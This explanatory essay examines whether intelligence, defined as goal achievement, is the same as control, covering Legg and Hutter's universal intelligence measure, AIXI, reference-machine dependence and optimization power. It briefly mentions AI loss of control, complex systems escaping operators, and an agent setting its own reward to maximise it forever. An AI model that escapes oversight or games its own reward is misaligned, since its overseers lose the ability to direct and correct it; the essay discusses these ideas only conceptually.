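# Intelligence as goal achievement, and whether intelligence and control are the same thing

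## What is being defined, and three meanings of control

Neither intelligence nor control has an agreed definition. Artificial intelligence researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The best-known version of this definition is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's from 2007. Engineers usually use "control" to mean keeping some quantity, such as a temperature, at a chosen value, while in politics and everyday speech it more often means getting one's way. If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, it is hard to say how being intelligent differs from being in control, and some writers hold that there is no difference.

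In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the essayist Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts a conversation in which someone asked him what intelligence is. He answered that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel conceded that he had "basically defined intelligence as power", and that by that definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. It is not obvious whether the mistake lies in the definition or in a loose reading of "ability".

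The same overlap appears when control is the term being defined. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to "set and get goals".

### Agents, goals and rewards

An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets observations from. Suppose the agent is a cleaning robot in a two-room flat. At each step it observes which room it is in and whether the floor there is dirty, and it can either clean or move to the other room. A goal is a set or ranking of outcomes by which someone judges success; here the goal is a clean flat, and the owner chose it. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into its next action, such as "if the floor is dirty, clean it; otherwise change rooms". Reward is a number the agent receives at each step as a running measure of success,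 such as one point for each clean room.

The reward makes it possible to compare policies. If both rooms start dirty and the run lasts four steps, a robot following the policy just given cleans, moves, cleans and moves again, collecting 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 = 6 points. A robot that cleans at every step never leaves the first room and collects 4. If the door between the rooms is shut, the better policy also earns only 4, although nothing about the robot has changed. Much of the dispute over intelligence and control concerns cases like this, where an agent's success depends partly on its policy and partly on its situation.

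A description of an agent can also include what happens inside it. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent as three sequences: its percepts, internal states and actions. The robot's score depends only on what its actions do to the flat, so any robot that behaved the same way would get the same 6 points, whatever happened inside it.

### The feedback loop

Control engineering is based on a loop of sensing, comparing and acting. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter by Franklin, Powell and Emami-Naeini, explains the loop with a household thermostat. The user picks a temperature, called the set point, and the controller compares it with a sensor's measurement of the room. If the room is too cold, the controller opens the furnace's gas valve. Once the room is slightly warmer than the set point, the controller closes the valve.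 The house then loses heat to the outdoors, and after the temperature drops a little, the cycle repeats. In the chapter's example, it is 50°F outside and the set point jumps from 55°F to 65°F at 6 a.m. The furnace heats the room to 65°F and then keeps it within a narrow range around that temperature.

Wind, open doors and heat leaking through the walls are disturbances, meaning influences on the temperature that the thermostat does not switch on or off. The thermostat responds only to the gap between the measured temperature and the set point, so it needs no information about which disturbance caused the gap.

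The chapter's cruise-control example puts numbers on what feedback buys. In a simplified car, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph and each 1% of uphill gradient takes off 5 mph. A controller that never reads the speedometer can set the throttle to the wanted speed divided by ten. At 65 mph this works perfectly on the flat, but a 1% hill slows the car to 60. A feedback controller instead sets the throttle $u$ to ten times the gap between the wanted speed $r$ and the measured speed $y$. With $w$ for the gradient in percent, the two equations are

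$$u = 10(r - y), \qquad y = 10u - 5w,$$

and solving them gives

$$y = \frac{100r - 5w}{101}.$$

The same hill now slows the car by about 0.05 mph, a hundredth of the earlier loss. But the car runs about 0.6 mph too slow even on level ground, because the throttle stays open only while the car is below its target speed.

A feedback loop controls what its sensor measures, which may not be what the user cares about. A thermostat next to a fireplace can hold its reading at 68°F while someone in the study is cold. Even a thermostat, which is about the simplest controller there is, does a little prediction. A panel of control engineers chaired by Richard Murray noted in *Overview of the Field* (2002) that furnaces and sensors respond with a delay, so a good thermostat turns the heating off before the room reaches the set point.

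### Three meanings of control

Murray's panel also warned that "control" has many meanings, which vary between communities. People mix up at least three of these meanings when they discuss intelligence.

The thermostat has control in the engineer's sense: it reliably brings a variable to a chosen state despite disturbances. The same description fits more complicated outcomes than temperature. "Reliably" rules out luck, so an honest lottery player cannot control whether they win. "Despite disturbances" rules out things that would have happened anyway, so humanity does not control the sunrise. Chin and colleagues' definition also excludes both.

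Power is how much an agent could achieve from its position, given its resources, authority and options. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses "control" in nearly this sense, for the set of actions a system can execute under its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authorizations. Shutting the door on the cleaning robot shrinks that set without changing the robot's policy. Luuk measures intelligence separately, by how often a system's proposed hypotheses pass an experimental test when rival systems have the same knowledge and computing budget.

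A list of available actions is only a rough guide to power, though. Someone who owns a boat and someone who owns a truck have different options, and which of them can achieve more depends on where they want to go. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the general point that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without substantive information about its final goals.

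The third meaning is controllability, or how well someone can direct a system toward their own goals. Armies use "control" this way for a commander's authority over subordinate units, and managers use it for getting staff to carry out a strategy. The essay *Control* (tsvibt, 2022) groups together setting the target of a thermostat-like device, giving orders and regulating an industry, because in each case one party sets a criterion and another applies it. A request to a free person does not belong in this group, because the person can refuse.

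A thermostat has both control and controllability, since it holds the temperature steady and the householder can change the setting. Larger machines can have one without the other. In *The Varieties of the Technological Control Problem*, Elkus (2019) traces the worry about losing control of machines to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and observes that complex feedback systems can easily escape the control of well-trained operators.

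Most writing on AI "loss of control" is about controllability, meaning whether people can constrain what an AI system does. Chin and colleagues think this leaves out what people mostly care about, which is whether they can still get what they need, such as a reliable supply of food. They argue that AI could disrupt this ability without gaining control of anything itself, and that people might keep the ability without directly controlling the AI. They define control as being able to choose realistic goals that would not come about anyway, and then to reach them dependably. This definition overlaps with the other meanings because it requires a working feedback loop and enough capacity to act, but it also requires that whoever is in control chose the goal. They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it, so the householder is in control and the thermostat is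 her instrument. The cleaning robot's score doesn't include this requirement, since it would be the same whoever wanted the flat clean.

"Intelligence is control" is therefore a different claim under each meaning. In the engineer's sense, it means that intelligence is the ability to bring about chosen states despite disturbances, so a thermostat has a little. In the sense of power, it implies that Stalin was highly intelligent because he was powerful. In the sense of controllability, it implies that more intelligent systems are easier for others to direct, whereas the usual fear is that advanced AI will be harder to direct. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another without contradiction. The forum essay *Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information* (2026) accepts a version of the first and rejects the second. It treats intelligence as how well a system steers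 energy, and the amount of energy as power. It therefore grants the thermostat a tiny amount of intelligence, but denies that a bomb is more intelligent than a mathematician merely because it releases more energy in a second than she uses in a week.

### Identity, correlation and implication

If intelligence is control in the strict sense of identity, the two words name one property, and nothing could have either without the other. Both come in degrees, so any two agents would also have to rank in the same order on each. One clear case of an agent that is more intelligent than another but has less control would refute the identity.

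Correlation is a much weaker relation. Height and weight correlate among people, even though a few tall people are light. But a correlation is specific to a population, and one that holds among humans may fail among machines. Another possible relation is one-way implication, as every square is a rectangle but many rectangles are not squares. Perhaps whatever has control must have some intelligence, or whatever has intelligence must have some power. These are separate claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

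The exchange around Patel's essay involves all three relations. Stalin is a counterexample to the claim that intelligence and control are identical, at least where control means power. Patel also suggests that extreme power might correlate even more weakly with skill at abstract reasoning than with height. He gives no figures, but even a strong correlation would not make intelligence and control the same thing. One reader asked in reply whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If not, great power requires some minimum of intelligence even though the most powerful people are not the most intelligent, and Patel and the reader can both be right.

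Counterexamples work only when both sides agree on what the words apply to. A person who defines intelligence as control in the engineer's sense can accept that a thermostat is very slightly intelligent and conclude that ordinary usage is too narrow. We need a standard for good definitions to judge whether that conclusion is a discovery or just a way to avoid the counterexample.

### How to judge a definition

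The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard answer in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called the replacement of a vague concept by a more exact one "explication". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap explains, no explication is the correct one; it can only be better or worse for a purpose. Carnap judged candidates by four criteria, each a matter of degree:

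- **Similarity.** People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one, though considerable differences are acceptable.
- **Exactness.** The rules for its use are explicit enough to connect it with other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** It helps researchers to state general laws.
- **Simplicity.** This matters least, and mostly decides between concepts that do equally well on the rest.

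His example was "fish", an everyday word that once covered whales. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them. It was less similar to the everyday concept but more useful in biology.

Wang and Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, both apply the criteria to intelligence before proposing their own definitions. For similarity, Wang requires that a definition cover a normal human being, allow for non-human intelligence, and exclude ordinary sorting programs. He also places the commercial use of "intelligent" to mean "more powerful" outside the word's core meaning. That would quickly settle the Stalin case, but it is a judgment about usage that someone could contest. Chen's blunter example is the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but which nobody would accept as a definition of intelligence.

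Wang objects that it is inexact to define intelligence through equally vague words such as "mind" or "thinking". Chen adds that a term should mean the same thing for humans and machines. "Memory" fails this test because we can add more of it to a computer but not to a person. "Control" also fails unless the writer says which meaning they intend.

Wang and Chen differ more on what makes a definition fruitful. For Wang, a fruitful definition guides the design of a system by specifying which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. Chen asks whether researchers can test the definition at a reasonable cost, and whether a system that does better in the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it.

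They also combine the criteria differently. Wang expects a compromise in which each researcher weights the four subjectively, while Chen rejects any definition that is seriously deficient on even one. This difference could matter a great deal for the claim that intelligence is control. Using one concept instead of two is simpler, and engineers already have exact mathematics for feedback. Wang's method would let those advantages make up for the oddity of calling a thermostat intelligent, but Chen's would not if the departure from ordinary use were large enough. The right strictness may depend on what the definition is for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which applies Carnap's criteria to artificial general intelligence, notes that people who only need a shared vocabulary can tolerate vagueness that would be unacceptable for judging someone's claim to have built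 such a system.

Peter Strawson objected to the whole method, arguing that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems exist only because ordinary words are vague, so a problem that vanishes under a more exact vocabulary was never a real one. In his own work on probability, Carnap found that rival theorists were explicating two different things, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no single concept could replace both. "Intelligence" might also need two concepts, one for how good an agent's policy is and another for how much the agent achieves in its particular situation.

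## Intelligence as achieving goals in many environments

The best-known definition of intelligence as goal achievement began as a summary of other people's definitions. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 of them: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, Robert Sternberg as skill in achieving whatever you want from life in your own society, and Edwin Boring as whatever intelligence tests measure.

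Legg and Hutter nevertheless found three recurring features. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it involves succeeding at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. They combined them into a one-sentence definition, in which intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments.

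Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted a measure of intelligence that would work for a dog, a fly or a chatbot as well as for a person. In *Universal Intelligence*, they explain why human tests are unsuitable. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so it means little for machines, whose abilities may differ by orders of magnitude and change with every advance in technology. Some IQ tests also include remembering digits or doing sums, which are trivial for a computer. Biological success is no better as a standard, because if it meant leaving the most offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

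The one-sentence definition does not mention most of the abilities that psychologists list, such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience. *Universal Intelligence* treats them as causes of success. An agent that could not plan or learn would fail in some environments, so a measure of success across many environments captures these abilities without naming them, along with any useful ones that humans lack. Much of the case for the definition depends on this argument, because it explains why such different definitions seem to be about one thing, and because nobody has to decide in advance which mental abilities matter.

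Someone who thinks intelligence is the reasoning itself and success is only a symptom of it will not accept defining intelligence as goal achievement. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes roughly that view. It proposes to measure the computational capacity that makes goal achievement possible, without specifying any goals. Legg and Hutter grant that an agent without goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but reply that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

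Legg and Hutter's definition also doesn't depend on how an agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. Legg and Hutter answer that if such a machine really succeeded across a huge range of environments, it would have an amazing ability, whatever produced it. They leave out efficiency too, so a rat that could learn as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain is smaller. François Chollet disagrees, and his rival definition takes into account what an agent needed to acquire its skills. Chen nevertheless considers Legg and Hutter's definition among the closest to a consensus on what intelligence means for both humans and machines.

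### McCarthy, Sutton and Russell

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, similarly defines intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The qualifier "computational" excludes strength, money and rank. Two people who work out the same plan for moving a piano are equally intelligent by this definition, even if only one of them can lift it. McCarthy says no solid definition yet exists that does not refer to humans, because researchers cannot say in general which kinds of computation count as intelligent. Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by scoring results and ignoring the computation.

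Both definitions need an account of what a goal is. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), defended McCarthy's wording in a 2016 essay, *The Definition of Intelligence*, and returned to the subject in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020). According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the 2016 essay, Sutton asks whether a thermostat is trying to achieve anything. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to answer that a system has a goal, relative to an observer, when describing it that way helps the observer understand its behaviour. A householder can usefully think of the thermostat as trying to keep the room at 68°F, while a technician looking inside it may do better to think of a switch and a wire. This account explains what a goal is, but it also means that whether something is intelligent depends partly on the observer.

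In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell defines machines as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. The word "expected" matters because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. *Universal Intelligence* illustrates this with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and, for each one, asks "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After a dozen rounds any sensible person says yes every time, but in the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot anyone who does. A dim player who has noticed no pattern may say no and live. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what the players knew. On these definitions, intelligence means acting in ways that would usually bring success, even if they fail in a particular case.

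### The formula

To turn their definition into a numerical measure, Legg and Hutter needed a way for an agent to learn its goal. A designer could build the goal in, but then each agent would have only one. Someone could explain it in words, but that would exclude dogs and many machines. Legg and Hutter instead use reward, much as animal trainers use treats. The environment sends a reward with each observation and determines what earns it, while the agent always aims to collect reward. A full description of an environment therefore includes the goal, so it specifies a complete test.

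In their example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads, winning $1 if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

Legg and Hutter note that this arrangement, with the parts renamed, is the one control engineers use for a controller and the system it regulates. They also admit that putting reward in the environment is a simplification. The pain of touching a hot stove arises inside a person, so a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the world. They cannot let the agent set its own reward, because the perfect agent would then give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

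The definition next needs a measure of how well an agent does in a single environment. If the measure is total reward, the result depends on when you stop counting. Suppose a quick agent soon finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while an explorer averages 0.2 for 80 rounds and then earns 1.0 every time. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards at a fixed rate, but the rate then determines how far ahead an agent should look. A rate of 5% a round, for example, gives a horizon of about 20 rounds. Legg and Hutter did not want intelligence to depend on such a setting, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then has its own balance between early and late reward. The agent's value in an environment, written $V_\mu^\pi$ for agent $\pi$ and environment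 $\mu$, is the total reward it can expect there.

The definition includes every computable environment, meaning one where a program could calculate the probability of each possible next observation and reward. This allows for chance, since a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. The definition probably covers the physical world too, because no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

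There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that when several hypotheses fit the data you should prefer the simplest. IQ tests already rely on this principle. For example, test-takers are expected to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Nobody thinks 58 is the intelligent answer, even though the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$ and gives 58 for $k = 5$.

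Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low $K$ because a short loop prints it. A long random string has a high $K$ because no program much shorter than the string will do. Since a bit has two possible values, each extra bit halves the weight, and an environment of complexity $K(\mu)$ gets the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Multiplying each weight by the agent's value and adding up over the set $E$ of all these environments gives the agent's universal intelligence:

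$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

The weights depend on the length of an environment's description, not the difficulty of its task, and simple environments are not necessarily easy. An environment could also have a very intricate structure and still give full reward whatever the agent does.

Every agent faces the same environments on the same terms, so differences in score come from differences in policy. For the cleaning robot, the flat with the door open and the flat with the door shut are two environments, and both count toward every robot's total. A robot therefore gains nothing from happening to work in the open flat. This begins to answer the complaint that goal achievement is just another name for power.

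The appeal to Occam's razor is a weaker part of the argument. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) groups the definition with many others that tie intelligence to performance in decision making, but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the mathematics. Legg and Hutter reason that an agent has to guess what kind of environment it is in, that intelligent agents favour simple hypotheses when they guess, and that a test should therefore reward doing so on average. But favouring simple hypotheses helps only where they tend to be true. The formula assumes a population of environments where they do, so it cannot also be evidence that favouring them is intelligent.

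*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats Legg and Hutter's measure as a special case of a broader definition, framed in terms of the ability to generate new examples of a concept. Their measure follows when the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward in this environment" and the reward signal measures how close each attempt comes.

### From a random agent to AIXI

One argument for the formula is that it ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low because it fails to exploit even the simplest regularities. Deep Blue, IBM's championship chess computer, also scores very low. It excels at chess, but chess has little weight in the formula because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best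 reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The basic learner would lose every chess game to Deep Blue, but it scores higher because it gets some reward in a great many environments.

Better learners score higher still. An agent that remembers two steps back can learn to alternate between two actions, which the table-keeper cannot do because it does not record its last action. Neither agent does well on a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward immediately and climbing gives none until the agent slides down. In the first two rounds of Legg and Hutter's version, resting twice gives a total reward of about 0.05, while climbing then sliding gives 0.25. To see that climbing is better, an agent needs to add up the next two rewards instead of considering only the next one.

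These comparisons are easy because each agent in the series can do nearly everything its predecessor can. Legg and Hutter say it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complicated agents scores higher. They do not know where humans would rank. The human brain specializes in handling information from human senses, so a person might not score much better than some learning algorithms. That would be awkward for a definition of intelligence, because similarity to the existing concept is one of Carnap's criteria, and most people are more confident that humans are intelligent than they are in any formula.

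AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described several years earlier, gets the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-authored, explains how it works. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler ones more probability. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted the observation badly become less probable. It then chooses the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses and weighted by their current probability. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because this calculation already favours trying something new when doing so is likely to yield information that leads to more reward later.

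Genewein and colleagues state that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when you average over all computable environments with these weights, though an agent specialized for one environment may beat it there. This is unsurprising, because Legg and Hutter derived their score from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a policy has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence if and only if it is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it would earn the most reward on average if the chosen starting probabilities were right.

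AIXI is also a learning method. It begins with no data, so Genewein and colleagues say the fair comparison is with the algorithm that trains a language model, not with the finished model. A trained model could beat an untrained AIXI on a benchmark, but that wouldn't show which is the better learner.

No computer can run AIXI, because finding the shortest program for an environment is not computable. AIXI considers only computable environments, so it cannot represent an environment that contains another AIXI, which would be uncomputable. It cannot represent itself as part of the world either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and have to reason about one another.

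### How the choice of machine changes the score

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A task that involves sorting lists takes a shorter program in a language built for lists than in one that isn't. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore always defined relative to some universal computer, called the reference machine, so the intelligence score also depends on which machine is chosen.

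In a simple case, there are only two environments, A and B. On one reference machine, A has a complexity of 3 bits and B has a complexity of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist scores 0 in A and 1 in B, while a generalist scores 0.6 in both. On another reference machine, the two complexities may be swapped because B has a shorter program than A.

| | A = 3 bits, B = 5 bits | A = 5 bits, B = 3 bits |
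|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The generalist wins by three to one on the first machine and loses on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The choice of machine can greatly change an environment's weight, $2^{-K}$, even when it changes $K$ by only a few bits. Any universal computer can run a program that imitates any other, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to $K$. Kolmogorov complexity is usually defended on these grounds, with the conclusion that the choice of machine hardly matters. For prediction, the bound limits the number of extra mistakes a bad choice can cause. But each bit added to $K$ halves the weight. The swap above moved each environment by two bits and changed its weight by a factor of four, and a change of twenty bits would change it by a factor of about a million.

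Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found no limit to how much a bad prior (AIXI's starting probabilities) can harm AIXI. Their main construction is called a dogmatic prior. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it starts with 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture of environments.

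AIXI with this prior almost never departs from the policy. Departing is worth something only if the threat is false, which has a probability of about 1%, so its expected value is below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Following the policy is better as long as its expected value is above 0.01. AIXI also never learns that the threat is false, because everything it observes while following the policy fits the threatening environment exactly as well as the ordinary ones, so the probabilities don't change.

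An AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can have an intelligence score, measured on an ordinary machine, that is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine. And any given AIXI scores almost zero on some machine. To prove this last result, we can choose a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999.

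For agents with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also found a machine that makes all policies equally good. On this machine, each environment's program begins with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions. Every scrambling is equally likely, so on average the agent's choice of actions makes no difference during its lifetime.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality", which Hutter co-wrote, concludes that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of universal Turing machine. The 2007 paper had claimed that universal intelligence does not depend on any subjective criteria, but that claim is false without some principled way to choose the machine. The proofs establish only that terrible machines exist. They don't show how much intelligence scores would vary between reasonable ones.

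### Replies

Legg and Hutter had already acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change the order of agents. They suggested using only simple machines, and expected highly intelligent agents to score about the same across them. This restriction seems reasonable, since the dogmatic machine does look contrived, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by assuming that machines are more likely to imitate one another when they can do so with short programs, and looking for a stable probability for each machine. Leike and Hutter report that no such probability exists.

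They also consider accepting only machines that a short program can translate to and from a standard one. Somebody would still have to choose the standard, and the rule might not exclude much. By their figures, a dogmatic machine that makes AIXI follow a given policy whenever that policy's expected value is above 0.001 can imitate the standard machine with at most 10 extra bits. The program for translating in the other direction can also be short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

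Researchers could agree on a single reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which is about prediction rather than agents, suggests adopting a "Schelling point" machine, one that people could converge on because it stands out. Everyone could then write programs in their favourite language and supply an interpreter for it. This would make scores comparable, but switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer. Agreeing on a machine would therefore settle part of the answer as well as the unit of measurement.

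A different reply is to let agents practise. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that a very powerful agent such as AIXI will score well on any reference machine if it can train on sample environments before the test. This seems right for the machine that punishes AIXI's first action, since one bad experience would teach AIXI to start differently next time. Practice helps less if AIXI's own prior is dogmatic. That agent would follow the same policy throughout its practice, and would learn about the alternatives only if the reward it expected from that policy fell almost to zero.

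The best reply is probably to choose a machine that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness describe a complex reference machine that would give each challenge a probability matching how often it comes up in reality. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it. A score based on a realistic machine would estimate how much an agent could be expected to achieve in a world like ours, which is what most people want to know, but it would be less universal. Legg and Hutter based their measure on computation to avoid favouring the problems that happen to matter to humans, and a realistic machine favours the problems of one particular world.

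### Approximating the score

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can tell whether a program that is still running will ever finish. Legg and Hutter do not think this counts against the definition, and they compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians test for as many as they can. If passing those tests were the definition, an orderly sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. On this view, a practical test of intelligence should approximate the definition rather than replace it.

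Legg and Veness built such a test in 2011 and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generated environments by writing programs at random. Each additional bit makes a particular program half as likely to turn up, so short programs appear more often and get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. In the C-test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, finding the complexity of a 15-symbol program had meant running over 2 trillion programs. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the sampled environments.

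Their reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol so that environments could involve chance. In each round, the environment's program reads the agent's actions and writes out a reward between −100 and +100 and an observation. The researchers discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. The first bit of each program determines whether the sign of every reward is reversed, so an agent acting at random averages zero.

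They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled environments. The simplest acted at random. The next tracked the average reward of each action and ignored its observations. Three more used versions of Q-learning, a standard method for learning how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The most advanced was MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents' scores rose in this order. In shorter runs, every agent that learns did worse, and MC-AIXI no longer scored highest because its more complex model takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations to plan with steadily raised its score. Letting it use more of its history helped up to a depth of 8 and then seemed to stop helping, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

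Legg and Veness also varied the machine by changing the number of symbols on its tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapping the order in which it wrote rewards and observations, and raising the limit on computation. The results stayed qualitatively the same. BF was the first and only reference machine they tried. They took this as a hopeful sign, but called it one data point.

This is evidence that a simple machine can give sensible rankings, but it is limited. All the variants are close relatives of one language. The agents differ so much in sophistication that most reasonable tests would probably rank them in the same order, which is also the order the researchers expected. It would be more informative to test whether two unrelated machines produce the same ranking for a pair of agents whose order is in doubt.

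Another experiment Legg and Veness discuss suggests that the choice of environments can matter a great deal. Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tested humans and a simple Q-learning program in small environments with 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states. The humans did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect this is because the environments' random structure suits an algorithm better than a person. They may well be right, but BF's environments were not obviously more suitable for people, since Legg and Veness found that many of those environments looked incomprehensible by a length of about 30 symbols.

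Later researchers have mostly changed what they sum over. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) names incomputability as a major limitation and uses games as a more practical set of environments. The C-test uses letter sequences, such as a, d, g, j, whose next letter is m. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes a version of the test that takes language models as its reference. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, weights each task for difficulty, and scores performance on it between 0 and 1. The total score also depends on an agent's hardware as well as its algorithm, so the same program can be more intelligent on a better computer. This makes the measure depend partly on the agent's situation, although it was supposed to depend only on the agent's policy.

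Legg and Hutter now use the score mainly as an ideal. Genewein and colleagues say that their use of it is "not literal". It gives them a continuous scale, on which they place a system about as capable as the median human, then one that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, and finally AIXI as the unreachable end point. They allow that someone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could include only tasks that interest humans now or in the future. But anyone who limits the formula to a finite set of tasks has to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count. The 2007 paper had criticized a rival proposal, based on performance in a range of games and tasks, for leaving those same two choices open.

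## Intelligence as efficient steering towards preferred outcomes

Legg and Hutter score an agent by the reward it could expect across every computable environment. In *Optimization*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) instead starts from a single outcome and asks how likely chance would have been to produce something at least as good. One of his examples is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly $10^{29}$ atoms. Almost none of the other ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle, and almost any rearrangement of the air conditioner's parts would stop it working, so the designers had to find a design among the tiny fraction of possible arrangements that work.

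Optimization, in Yudkowsky's sense, means steering events towards outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. The term covers choosing one design from many candidates as well as guiding a process while it runs. It also covers natural selection, which has no mind but produces organisms that are very good at reproducing. Calling something an optimizer is useful when its results are easier to predict than its steps. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a foreign city. You can be confident of reaching the airport even if you can't predict any of the turns.

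### Optimization power

Suppose the cleaning robot now works in a building with ten rooms, each either clean or dirty, and the owner wants as many clean rooms as possible. The building has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible states. To score the robot, rank the states by their number of clean rooms, count those at least as good as the one the robot reached, and divide by 1,024. The negative base-2 logarithm of that fraction is the robot's optimization power in bits. If $X$ is the set of possible outcomes and $x$ is the outcome reached,

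$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes in } X \text{ at least as good as } x}{\text{number of outcomes in } X}.$$

| Clean rooms | States at least as good | Optimization power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |
| 0 | 1,024 | 0 bits |

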